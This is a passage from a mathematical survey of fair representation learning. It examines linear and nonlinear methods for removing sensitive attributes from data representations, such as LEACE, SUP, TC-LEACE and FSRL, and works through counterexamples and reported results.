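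If we instead keep X₂ − 0.6X₁, its covariance with X₁ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and since the two are jointly normal, they are independent. By the lemma, this coordinate contains no information about Z, so no predictor that uses it alone can beat a coin toss.

Leakage can be worse in higher dimensions because many weak correlations add up. Suppose 50 of the kept coordinates each have a correlation of only 0.1 with X₁ and are uncorrelated with one another. Their best weighted sum has a correlation of √(50 × 0.01), or 0.71, with X₁, and its sign matches Z 75% of the time.

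*Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also removes directions by orthogonal projection and again concludes that the result is independent of Z.

### Right angles, zero covariance and independence

Three different relations between a kept direction c and a sensitive direction b are easy to confuse.

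| Relation | Condition | What follows for the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| Right angle | cᵀb = 0 | Nothing, without further assumptions |
| Covariance-orthogonal | cᵀΣb = 0 | Zero covariance with Z, if the linearity condition holds |
| Independent | cᵀX independent of bᵀX | Independence from Z |

With several directions, the last relation has to hold for all the kept coordinates jointly.

The first two relations coincide when X is white or b is a principal component of X, since Σb is then a multiple of b. SUP could have obtained covariance-orthogonality by whitening the vectors before projecting them. The last two relations coincide when X is normal, because uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent.

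All three are therefore the same for standard normal X. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) uses this case to illustrate its method. The target and the attribute each depend on a few directions plus noise, and removing the sensitive directions by orthogonal projection gives a representation independent of the attribute. SUP's theorem is correct in this setting.

Normality also justifies the inference that Tan and colleagues draw from their Proposition 1. They assume that the kept part and Z are jointly normal, which is impossible for a two-valued attribute. They need to assume instead that X is normal, and Z can then have any distribution. Under this assumption, the kept part and the sensitive part are jointly normal and uncorrelated, hence independent, so by the lemma the kept part is independent of Z.

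Proposition 1 requires only an elliptical distribution, which does not guarantee independence. Let X₁ and X₂ follow a bivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom and no correlation. Such a pair can be written as two independent standard normal variables divided by the same random number. X₁ and X₂ are dependent because a small divisor makes both large in magnitude.

Let Z be 1 when the absolute value of X₁ exceeds 0.765, which happens half the time. Removing X₁ leaves X₂, which has zero covariance with Z by the proposition. But a large absolute value of X₂ makes a small divisor more likely, and so a large absolute value of X₁. The best rule is to guess Z = 1 when the absolute value of X₂ exceeds about 1.12, which is right 56.7% of the time. If the vector has many more coordinates that share the same divisor, the divisor can be estimated almost exactly from them, and the accuracy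 approaches 64%.

If Z is the sign of X₁ instead, X₂ reveals nothing about Z, because the divisor doesn't affect signs. So the second premise is sufficient but not necessary. In practice, nobody knows in advance how Z depends on the sensitive part, so a method can't rely on cases like this one.

No choice of linear directions gives independence for this t distribution, because the shared divisor makes any two directions dependent. But the nonlinear function X₂/√(3 + X₁²) is exactly independent of X₁, because the spread of X₂ at a given value of X₁ is proportional to √(3 + X₁²).

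### The equalized-odds half of the theorem

In the second half of Theorem 6.1, on equalized odds, Shi and colleagues add the condition that the target subspace lies inside the sensitive subspace, and conclude that the kept part is independent of Z given Y. In the proof they repeat the earlier mistake, inferring that the kept part is independent of the target's part of X because the kept directions are at right angles to the target subspace.

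Adding the missing premise, that the kept part is independent of the sensitive part, makes the result useless. Y depends on X only through the target subspace, which lies inside the sensitive part, so the lemma applies with Y in place of Z and the kept part is independent of Y too. A classifier trained on the kept part can do no better than one that ignores the representation. Constant predictions satisfy equalized odds without any projection.

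Even with the premise added, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. An example in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why, although the paper uses it for a different purpose. Let Y and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let X be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. X is independent of Y and independent of Z, so both subspaces contain only the origin, there is nothing to remove, and every condition of the theorem holds. But once Y is known, X determines Z. The proof misses this case because it treats Y as an exact function of X. The conclusion follows if the pair (Y, Z), taken jointly, is independent of X given the sensitive part.

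In the text after the theorem, Shi and colleagues state the condition the other way round, with the sensitive subspace inside the target subspace. Under this version, removing the sensitive subspace can leave information that helps predict the target, but it does not ensure equalized odds. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, let Z be the sign of X₁, and let Y be 1 when both variables are positive and 0 otherwise. Removing X₁ leaves X₂, which is independent of Z and helps predict Y. Suppose a classifier predicts Y = 1 whenever X₂ is positive. When X₁ is negative, Y is always 0, so the false positive rate is 50%. When X₁ is positive and Y is 0, X₂ must be negative, so the false positive rate is zero. Some violation was inevitable because Y depends on Z, so the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds described in the first section applies.

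Shi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of SUP that real data usually violate the theorem's condition. But given the missing premise, SUP can keep information useful for predicting Y only when that condition fails. The theorem therefore can't explain the smaller gaps in true positive rates that they measured on biographies and tweets, and the experiments are the only evidence for those smaller gaps.

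### An exact guarantee against linear predictors

A weaker guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of X. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call a representation linearly guarded if, for every convex loss function (such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression), no linear predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

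They proved that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every category of Z has the same mean vector, or equivalently when X has zero covariance with Z. If the means are equal, replacing each person's vector with the mean of their category makes any linear predictor give everyone the same output. For a convex loss, this replacement can't increase the expected loss, so the original predictor was no better than a constant. If the means differ, consider logistic regression at the best constant prediction. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference in means, so a small change in the weights reduces the loss.

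The guarantee covers expected losses and average scores, which is weaker than the abstract's claim to stop all linear classifiers. In the first section's example, with every man at 0 and the women split between −1 and +1, logistic regression can do no better than a constant prediction. But the rule "woman if the value exceeds 0.5" is right for every man and half the women, which is 75% overall if the groups are the same size. Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

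Many linear maps make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average. It has three steps:

1. Whiten X.
2. Delete the directions along which the category means differ, at right angles.
3. Undo the whitening.

In the tilted ellipse, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁). The second coordinate is the one that covariance-orthogonal removal keeps.

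### Why LEACE and sliced inverse regression agree

This agreement has a mathematical explanation. Suppose Z is categorical, Σ is invertible, and sliced inverse regression (SIR) uses one slice per category and keeps every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Let M be the space spanned by the differences between the category means and the overall mean.

SIR finds the directions Σ⁻¹m, for m in M. Covariance-orthogonal removal keeps the directions c for which cᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹m) = 0 for every m in M. As in the two-group case in the third section, the covariance matrix cancels, leaving cᵀm = 0, so the directions kept are those at right angles to M.

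Apart from a constant shift, LEACE multiplies X by a matrix whose null space is M. The rows of this matrix span the orthogonal complement of M, so the product is a one-to-one linear function of the coordinates that covariance-orthogonal removal keeps. Each representation can therefore be computed from the other, and the two contain the same information.

The same holds for any linear map that deletes M and nothing else. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* used one such map, projecting the original vectors orthogonally to the difference in means. SUP's basic error, then, is to project out SIR's directions Σ⁻¹m orthogonally instead of the mean differences m.

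He and colleagues compared LEACE on real data with SPLINCE, the method from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. The two methods delete the same direction when Z has two values. Linear models retrained on their outputs differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance).

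The choice of map matters when a model uses the edited vectors without retraining. Belrose and colleagues deleted information about parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, an earlier method that projects at right angles.

LEACE misses the same kinds of dependence as SIR. When Z depends only on the absolute value of a symmetric coordinate, the category means are already equal and LEACE changes nothing. It also leaves differences in spread. For example, if a kept coordinate is normal with mean zero in both groups, but has a standard deviation of 1 for women and 2 for men, guessing "man" whenever its absolute value exceeds 1.36 is right 66% of the time. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear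 predictor without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They note that in the worst case X could contain Z in encrypted form.

### Equal means overall and within each class

On BERT vectors of the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of logistic regression at predicting gender to chance, and it ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE. The occupation classifier's gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

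LEACE, like RLACE, targets gender across the whole sample, not within occupations. If a binary target is associated with Z, the mean representations of the groups defined by Z can't be equal both overall and within each class unless the representation loses its linear information about the target. Suppose women and men have the same mean among surgeons and the same mean among nurses. If a larger share of the men are surgeons, and surgeons and nurses have different means, then the overall means for women and men must differ. This result, proved by He and colleagues, is the linear counterpart of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also reports that most erasure methods leave high leakage within occupations on the biographies, even when they meet a limit on overall linear leakage.

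He and colleagues therefore propose a version called TC-LEACE, which deletes the difference in means within each class of the target. Because it deletes these differences directly, the choice of covariance matrix affects only the size of the edit, and TC-LEACE avoids the error in Tan and colleagues' pseudo-code for equalized odds.

They tested both versions on 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The two are strongly associated. The attackers are given the diagnosis and try to recover the attribute. The table gives their AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis.

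| | Unchanged | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model for collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Best attacker on chest tube | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear attacker on chest tube | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE preserves much more of the linear information about the diagnosis, with about the same leakage. Neither version comes close to preventing a neural network from detecting the tube.

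### Leakage from estimation error

These guarantees hold for the distribution, or for the sample used to fit the map, but the estimated direction is always slightly wrong for new people.

For white normal X, with Z the sign of X₁, the effect has a simple formula. Suppose the method removes a direction at an angle θ to the first axis. Among the kept directions, the one closest to the first axis has a correlation of sin θ with X₁. By the arcsine formula above, its sign matches Z with probability

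1/2 + θ/180°.

An error of 10 degrees therefore leaves 55.6% accuracy. The rough calculation for 300 coordinates in the second section gave an error of about 22 degrees with 3,000 observations, at which an attacker who knew the best direction could be right about 62% of the time. With 397,340 observations, the error fell to about 2 degrees and the attacker could be right about 51% of the time.

In whitened coordinates, the difference in means that remains after removal has a length of roughly √(4p/n) for two equally large groups, as long as the original difference is much larger than that. This length doesn't depend on the strength of the attribute, because a larger original difference makes the angle between the estimated and true directions smaller by the same factor. He and colleagues also conclude that the squared length grows with p/n and not with the strength of the signal. If the original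 difference is smaller than √(4p/n), the method mostly removes noise.

Errors in the estimate of the covariance matrix Σ do not add linear leakage as long as SIR and the removal step use the same estimate. The estimate then cancels just as the true matrix does, and only the errors in the category means remain.

Tests on the fitting sample cannot detect any of this. The category means in that sample are exactly equal after removal, so a linear model trained and tested on it will always appear unable to predict the attribute. He and colleagues tested this on face photographs from the CelebA dataset, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. After LEACE, linear attackers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new people.

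Small subgroups make the problem worse, which is a practical drawback of conditioning on the target. Only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit TC-LEACE showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and each vector had 768 coordinates. Among new patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.651 compared with 0.608. Fitting TC-LEACE on the vectors to be released instead reduced the linear attacker's AUROC to about chance for both diagnoses.

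### How far near-normality helps

The most realistic case in which linear removal works completely is a two-valued attribute whose groups are both Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Zero covariance then implies independence (see the first section), so even a neural network can't recover the attribute after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues claim less than this for LEACE. Covariance-orthogonal removal also gives independence in this case.

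Real representations are not exactly Gaussian, so Tan and colleagues appeal to Diaconis and Freedman's result that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look approximately normal. The result requires the data vectors to have nearly the same length and be nearly at right angles to one another, as *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) informally puts it.

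Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that such conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Most projections look like a mixture of normal distributions with different variances if, as the number of coordinates q grows, two independent draws are nearly at right angles and the squared length of X divided by q converges to some distribution. They look normal only if that ratio converges to a constant. The multivariate t distribution meets the conditions for a mixture, but its ratio does not converge to a constant because its shared divisor makes some vectors much longer than others. Its projections remain t-distributed however many coordinates it has.

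Dümbgen and Zerial also warn against inferring that a whole distribution is normal because several of its projections look normal. Their warning matters here, as an example shows. Let X be uniformly distributed on a sphere in 300 dimensions with radius √300, so that any few coordinates are very nearly independent standard normal variables. Let Z be 1 when the absolute value of X₁ exceeds its median, and 0 otherwise. After X₁ is removed, the squares of the other 299 coordinates sum to 300 − X₁², because every vector has the same length, so a predictor that computes this sum can recover Z every time.

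Rescaling the remaining vector to a fixed length, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their word vectors, would remove this clue but not solve the general problem. The kept part has hundreds of dimensions, and a theorem about a few dimensions at a time doesn't show that all of them together are independent of the sensitive part.

Near-normality supports a narrower claim about linear classifiers with a cut-off, which use the kept part only through a single direction c. If cᵀX and the sensitive coordinates are close to jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are close to independent, and by the approximate form of the lemma the classifier's decisions nearly satisfy demographic parity. But training selects c, and *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) treats projections that are far from Gaussian as the interesting ones, so a useful direction may not be typical.

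The results on face photographs fit this narrower claim. He and colleagues found that small neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903 on the same edited vectors from which linear attackers could recover almost nothing.

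## Nonlinear reductions and their deep estimators, 2013 to 2024

Nonlinear predictors can often recover an attribute after a linear method has removed it, as the neural networks did with the face photographs. One response is to compute nonlinear features of X and apply a linear method to them. Another is to drop linearity from the definition of sufficient dimension reduction and train a network to find the representation.

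### Linear removal in a nonlinear feature space

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether some kernel captures gender completely, so that removing gender from its function space would stop every nonlinear predictor. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each word vector, compute 1,024 features whose inner products approximate the kernel.
2. Play RLACE's game on these features to find one direction, and delete it.
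3. Train a neural network to turn each original vector into a new one whose features are as close as possible to the projected features.

With a Gaussian kernel, the network in the third step can only approximate its target features. The features of every vector have length one, because κ(x, x) = 1, and deleting a direction shortens them unless they had no component along it. No vector has the shortened features, so an exact match is impossible. An exact match would make the new vectors independent of gender, because two groups with the same average Gaussian features have the same distribution. With the approximation, even a classifier using the same Gaussian kernel recovered a word's gender lean 69% of the time on average.

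Combining kernels did not make the protection carry over to other predictors either. After removal with an equal mixture of all five kernels, a classifier using the same mixture predicted the attribute only at chance, but a small neural network predicted it as well as after removal with any single kernel. All the kernels, including the linear one, reduced the effect size in a word association test from 1.56 to about 0.74, so the test did not distinguish nonlinear removal from linear removal.

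*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, the 2026 paper that runs INLP on random features, also has difficulty converting its output back to ordinary vectors. The method adds a little noise to a vector x and appends 4,096 features of the form √(2/4096) · cos(ωᵀx + b), each with its own random frequency vector ω and phase b. INLP then produces a projection matrix for the extended vector. Because the language model needs a vector of the original length, the method keeps only the block of the matrix that acts on the original coordinates and multiplies x by that block.

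The final map is therefore linear, and it may remove no information. Suppose x has one coordinate, there is one random feature, and INLP deletes the direction (1, 1). The projection matrix has ½ on its diagonal and −½ elsewhere, so the block is ½, and halving x preserves all its information. The paper asserts that the block is itself a projection, but applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, whereas halving x twice gives x/4. In general, the block deletes a direction only if INLP removed a direction that involves no random features.

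The reported leakage is nevertheless low. On movie recommendations based on viewing history, the AUROC of a two-layer network predicting gender differed from chance by 0.219 before the treatment and by 0.009 afterwards. The recommendation model ranked the right film first in 40% of cases, down from 58%. The complete system also retrains parts of the language model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the projection. Shrinking some coordinates may also hide information from a network that trains only briefly.

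### From subspaces to functions

*A general theory for nonlinear sufficient dimension reduction* (Lee, Li and Chiaromonte, 2013) dropped the requirement that the reduction be linear. Under its definition, a function h(X) is sufficient for Z if Z is independent of X given h(X). Linear sufficient dimension reduction is the special case h(X) = BᵀX.

A nonlinear reduction can have far fewer dimensions than the central subspace. In an example from *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* (2014), the response depends on X only through X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + exp(X₄). The central subspace has four dimensions, but the value of this sum is a sufficient one-dimensional reduction.

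Any one-to-one transformation of a sufficient function h(X) is also sufficient, since either can be computed from the other. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the information in h(X), formally the collection of events it determines, rather than a particular formula. They proved that a unique smallest sufficient collection exists under a mild condition, which every categorical response satisfies. In the circle example from the second section, the central subspace did not exist because either coordinate alone was enough. In the nonlinear theory, X₁² and X₂² = 1 − X₁² are both sufficient, but they contain the same information and so determine the same collection.

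For a two-valued attribute, the smallest sufficient function is the probability P(Z = 1 | X), since every other sufficient function determines it. Finding it amounts to training a classifier that outputs accurate probabilities.

The linearity condition also disappears. Let f(X) be a function with mean zero that is uncorrelated with every function of h(X). Then E[f(X) | h(X)] = 0, and because X and Z are independent given h(X),

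E[f(X) | Z] = E[E[f(X) | h(X)] | Z] = 0.

In the linear proof, the irrelevant part of X was uncorrelated only with linear functions of the relevant part, so the proof also needed the linearity condition. Lee and colleagues based a generalized sliced inverse regression (SIR) on this argument. Like the kernel SIR of Tan and colleagues, it works with an n × n matrix.

### No canonical complement

Linear methods keep the orthogonal or covariance-orthogonal complement of a subspace. The functions uncorrelated with every function of h(X) also form a complement, but they don't guarantee a fair representation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, let h(X) = X₁, and let Z be the sign of X₁. Both X₂ and X₁X₂ are uncorrelated with every function of X₁, but dividing X₁X₂ by X₂ gives X₁, and hence Z.

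The lemma from the previous section still applies with h(X) in place of BᵀX, so a kept part K is independent of Z if it is independent of h(X). But many choices of K can satisfy this. Suppose X consists of two independent fair coin flips and Z is the first. The second flip is independent of Z, and so is whether the two flips agree. Either one, combined with Z, determines X, so each retains as much as a fair representation can. But the two together determine Z, so no fair part contains all the others. If the target is the second flip, keeping that flip predicts it perfectly, while keeping only whether the flips agree doesn't help predict it at all.

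In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the complement depends heavily on how one obtains h(X). The practical alternative is to learn K directly, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does with a projection that matches the groups' distributions. In some configurations, classifiers trained afterwards fell to near-chance accuracy.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that computes K from X and a decoder that reconstructs X from K and Z. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of the dependence between K and Z. For discrete variables, Simai et al. prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and K is exactly independent of Z, then K contains at least as much information about X as any other function of X that is independent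 of Z. Both choices in the coin example meet these conditions, so the theorem doesn't determine which one training will find.

Simai and colleagues note that training on finite data is not guaranteed to reach these conditions, but the results are strong. On BERT vectors of the biographies, a classifier trained after removal recovered gender about 56% of the time, close to chance, while occupation accuracy was about 74%. At similar leakage, the previous best method, Obliviator, reached an occupation accuracy of about 61%, even when it used the occupation labels during removal. With LLaMA vectors, occupation accuracy rose to about 81%, but gender accuracy also rose, to about 63%.

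### Distance covariance

Learning a representation directly requires a measure of dependence that can serve as a training objective. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Dimension Reduction for Supervised Representation Learning*, chose distance covariance, and so did the later fair methods. For a representation T and an attribute Z, its square is

dCov²(T, Z) = E[‖T − T′‖ ‖Z − Z′‖] − 2E[‖T − T′‖ ‖Z − Z″‖] + E‖T − T′‖ E‖Z − Z′‖,

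where (T′, Z′) and (T″, Z″) describe two other people drawn independently from the same population. If the averages are finite, the result is zero exactly when T and Z are independent. The formula uses only distances, so it works for categories, numbers and vectors of any length.

The first section's example is a small test case with equal numbers of men and women. Every man is at 0, half the women are at −1, and the other half are at +1. Z is 0 for men and 1 for women.

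- A random pair has different genders half the time, and the two people are then one unit apart. The first average is therefore 1/2.
- The average distance between any two people is 3/4. Pairs of men contribute nothing, mixed pairs contribute 1/2, and pairs of women contribute 1/4.
- The average difference in Z from a random person is 1/2 for both women and men. The second average is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and so is the last product.

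The total is 1/2 − 2 × 3/8 + 3/8 = 1/8. Ordinary covariance is zero here, but distance covariance detects the dependence. For two groups of equal size, the formula simplifies to (2B − W₀ − W₁)/8, where B is the average distance between members of different groups and W₀ and W₁ are the average distances within each group. Networks usually encode categories as vectors with a single 1, which puts different categories √2 apart, as *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes. That encoding would raise the result from 0.125 to 0.18.

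The size of the representation matters too. Each term of the formula contains exactly one distance between values of T. If a constant c multiplies the representation, every such distance grows by a factor of |c|, so

dCov²(cT, Z) = |c| dCov²(T, Z).

Doubling the representation in the example raises the result from 1/8 to 1/4. Dividing the original representation by 1,000 lowers the result to 0.000125, although it still determines everyone's gender. A network trained to minimise distance covariance can therefore lower it by shrinking its output, without removing any information.

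Huang and colleagues measure dependence with distance covariance, and they list as one of its properties that no transformation of X can increase its dependence on the response. Shi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues repeat this assumption in their papers on fair representations. The property holds for mutual information, which Huang and colleagues rejected because it is hard to estimate, but distance covariance can be increased by doubling X. Huang and colleagues use the correct scaling rule in one of their own proofs.

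### Training a sufficient representation

Deep dimension reduction, the method of Huang and colleagues, learns what to keep about a target Y and does not involve a sensitive attribute. It minimises

L(T) = −dCov²(T(X), Y) + λD(T(X)),

where D measures how far the distribution of T(X) is from a standard normal in d dimensions. The first term rewards dependence on the target. The second narrows the choice among equally informative representations and, as a by-product, fixes their scale. Huang and colleagues wanted independent coordinates and a distribution that looks the same after any rotation, and for two or more coordinates only a normal distribution with equal variances has both properties. A sufficient representation of this kind exists whenever some sufficient representation in d dimensions has a density and finite variance. The normal distribution by itself does not preserve information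 about the target, as *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* points out, so λ must not be too large.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the unknown density of T(X). The algorithm therefore estimates a ratio of densities with a second network. Each round works as follows:

1. Compute T(x) for a batch of observations and draw an equal number of standard normal vectors.
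2. Train the second network to distinguish the two sets. Its output gives an estimate of the ratio of their densities.
3. Move each T(x) a small step in the direction that brings the batch closer to a normal distribution.
4. Update the first network so that its outputs approach the moved points while their estimated distance covariance with Y grows.

Huang and colleagues claim that every sufficient, standard normal representation minimises L among standard normal representations. This is false, as the symmetric example from the second section shows. The response there, now called Y, is 1 when |X₁| exceeds its median. X₁ is a sufficient, standard normal representation, and dCov²(X₁, Y) is 0.07. Ranking people by |X₁| and replacing each value with the standard normal value of the same rank gives another standard normal representation. This one is positive exactly when Y = 1, and its squared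 distance covariance with Y is 0.23, so it has a lower L than X₁.

The proof splits one representation into a multiple of the other plus an uncorrelated remainder, and treats that remainder as independent. In this example the two representations are uncorrelated, so the remainder is the entire new representation, and the proof would imply that the new representation is independent of Y. The assumption that transformations cannot increase distance covariance also fails in this example, even with the scale fixed.

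### The convergence result

The main theorem states that the expected excess risk, the difference in L between the trained network and the ideal representation, tends to zero as the sample grows. It covers ReLU networks, which alternate linear maps with a step that sets negative values to zero. Their depth grows with log n, and their number of parameters grows roughly as n^(p/(p+2)), where p is the number of coordinates of X. The theorem makes two assumptions:

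- The ideal representation is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in X.
- For every network in the class, the ratio between the density of its output and the standard normal density is Lipschitz continuous and lies between two positive constants.

The second of Huang and colleagues' regularity conditions cannot hold as written. The class includes networks that give everyone the same output, and a constant output has no density. Its networks also have bounded outputs, so the ratio is zero beyond the bound. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the requirement for such an analysis more generally, as stability of the output distributions under the chosen divergence.

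Even if the assumptions held, the guarantee would be weak for representations of realistic length. The proof gives an error of order n^(−2/(p+2)) for the distance covariance term, but the stated network size supports only n^(−1/(p+2)). Even at the faster rate, halving the error with p = 300 coordinates would take 2¹⁵¹ times as many observations. Huang and colleagues also call the result asymptotic sufficiency, but they do not prove that every representation with a nearly minimal L is nearly sufficient, which asymptotic sufficiency would require.

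The method still predicts well. On a dataset of 515,345 songs, Huang and colleagues predicted the year of release from ten learned features with an average error of 8.8, compared with 9.2 for an ordinary neural network and 9.6 for SIR. On an antenna placement dataset, using five features, the errors were 2.1 for their method, 3.0 for the neural network and 30.4 for SIR. The comparison is unfair to SIR because they fitted a linear model to each method's features. SIR's features are themselves linear in X, so the resulting model is a restricted linear regression on X, and ordinary linear regression did about as badly on the antenna data.

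The ordinary network is the fairer benchmark, and on images the new method had little or no advantage over it. With 16 features, the two methods classified 94.3% and 94.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With 64 features, the ordinary network classified 95.1% correctly and the new method 94.5%.

*Deep nonlinear sufficient dimension reduction*, published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, presents a related method. Shi and colleagues group it with the work of Huang and colleagues because both train networks on an objective that characterises conditional independence. Both methods estimate the part of X that is informative about a response. When the response is a sensitive attribute Z, that is the part to remove, so fair methods need an objective that rewards independence from Z instead.

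## Deep networks trained to drop the attribute, early 2025

In spring 2025 Zhou and colleagues released Fair Sufficient Representation Learning (FSRL), and three of the four researchers behind SUP released Deep Fair Learning (DFL). Both methods train a network T to turn X into a new vector T(X) that depends strongly on the target Y and weakly on the sensitive attribute Z, and they measure dependence by distance covariance.

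Both methods apply the penalty directly to what the network keeps, rather than looking for a sensitive subspace to delete, so they don't need the premise missing from SUP's proof. If the distance covariance between T(X) and Z is exactly zero, the two are independent. But it is difficult to get the covariance to zero, or close enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

### The FSRL objective

FSRL minimises

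L(T) = −α dCov²(T(X), Y) + (1 − α) dCov²(T(X), Z) + λ D(T(X)).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between keeping information about Y and removing information about Z. The last term keeps T(X) close to a standard normal vector G. It is the energy distance

D = 2E‖T − G‖ − E‖T − T′‖ − E‖G − G′‖,

where T′ and G′ are independent copies, and it is zero exactly when T(X) is standard normal. Huang and colleagues had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence here and needed a second network to estimate it. Energy distance needs only the distances between points.

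Zhou and colleagues first train the network T to minimise an estimate of L, computed on batches of 128 people. They then freeze T and train an ordinary predictor of Y on its output, with no fairness constraint.

Their estimate of distance covariance averages over every set of four people in the batch, and a batch of 128 people contains about 10.7 million such sets. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), which uses distance covariance to penalise dependence on several attributes at once, computes an unbiased estimate from centred matrices of pairwise distances. For a batch of 128, each matrix has only 128 × 128 entries.

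### When the target and the attribute are independent

Theorem 1 of the FSRL paper covers the case where Y and Z are independent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a representation can then be both sufficient for Y and independent of Z, for any value of α.

The proof assumes that a representation with both properties exists, but the independence of Y and Z doesn't guarantee this. Let X be standard normal, and let Z be 1 when |X| exceeds 0.674, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. Let Y be the sign of X when Z = 1 and a coin flip when Z = 0. Y is then positive half the time in both groups, so Y and Z are independent. But a sufficient representation has to distinguish people whose Y is certain given X from people whose Y is a coin flip, so it reveals Z.

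Even where a fair and sufficient representation exists, the proof relies on Huang and colleagues' claim that every sufficient, standard normal representation maximises distance covariance with Y, to which the previous section gave a counterexample. The theorem also allows α = 1, where the objective no longer includes Z and so does not favour a fair minimiser over an unfair one.

The conclusion does hold in a simulation designed to make the two properties compatible. X had 50 independent normal coordinates, with Y depending on the first four and Z on the next four. FSRL made about as many errors as an unconstrained network, and its parity gap stayed small at every α from 0.1 to 1.

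### The linear Gaussian solution

Zhou and colleagues also work out a case where Y and Z are dependent. X is standard normal, Y depends on PᵀX plus noise, and Z depends on QᵀX plus noise. The columns of P have length one and are at right angles to one another, and so do those of Q. The fair directions are then the columns of

(I − QQᵀ)P.

The method takes the directions that matter for Y and subtracts their projections onto the sensitive subspace. Because X is standard normal, the result is independent of Z.

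The formula can be applied to one of the paper's own simulations. There the log-odds of Y = 1 are X₁ + 2X₂ − 4X₃ + X₄ + 2X₅ + 1, and the log-odds of Z = 1 are X₄ + 2X₅ + X₆ − 1. These two scores have a correlation of 0.40. Apart from its scale, the fair score is

X₁ + 2X₂ − 4X₃ + X₄/6 + X₅/3 − 5X₆/6,

which retains 84% of the variance of the target's score. X₆ has no effect on Y, but it enters with a negative weight to cancel what X₄ and X₅ still reveal about Z.

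This solution is the best only among linear representations. Suppose Z is the sign of X₁ and Y is |X₁|. Both depend on the same direction, so the formula returns zero. Yet |X₁| is independent of Z and determines Y. The main argument for using a network is that it can learn functions like |X₁|.

FSRL would not return the fair solution even with unlimited data, because it minimises a weighted sum and doesn't require zero dependence on Z. Tilting the fair direction slightly towards the target increases dependence on Y in proportion to the tilt, but increases the squared distance covariance with Z only in proportion to the tilt squared. A small enough tilt therefore lowers L for any α above zero.

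The resulting leak can be large. For example, if Y and Z are the two scores themselves, each rescaled to variance one, and only a single linear coordinate with variance one is allowed, the coordinate that minimises L has a correlation of 0.26 with the attribute's score at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the correlation is still 0.06.

### What the risk bound covers

Theorem 2 compares T̂, the network that minimises the estimated objective on n observations, with T₀, the minimiser of the true objective:

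E[L(T̂) − L(T₀)] ≤ C · n^(−β/(2β+p)).

Here p is the number of coordinates of X, C is a constant that doesn't depend on n, and β measures the smoothness of T₀ (roughly, how many derivatives it has). The theorem assumes that

- X lies in the unit cube, and Y and Z are bounded;
- every coordinate of T₀ has smoothness β;
- the networks have bounded outputs, a depth slightly above log n and about n^(p/(2β+p)) parameters.

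Huang and colleagues needed a condition on density ratios that their networks could not meet. Energy distance removes the need for that condition, which is a real improvement, but the bound still shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. With the simulations' 50 coordinates and a smoothness of β = 1 for T₀, halving the bound takes 2⁵² times as many observations. Sixteen times as many would be enough if β were 25.

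The bound covers the whole objective, not the dependence on Z separately. A network can come close to the minimum while depending on Z more than T₀ does, if it also depends more on Y. Even T₀ usually depends on Z somewhat, as the tilted direction illustrates. The theorem also assumes that T̂ exactly minimises the objective on the sample, which gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee.

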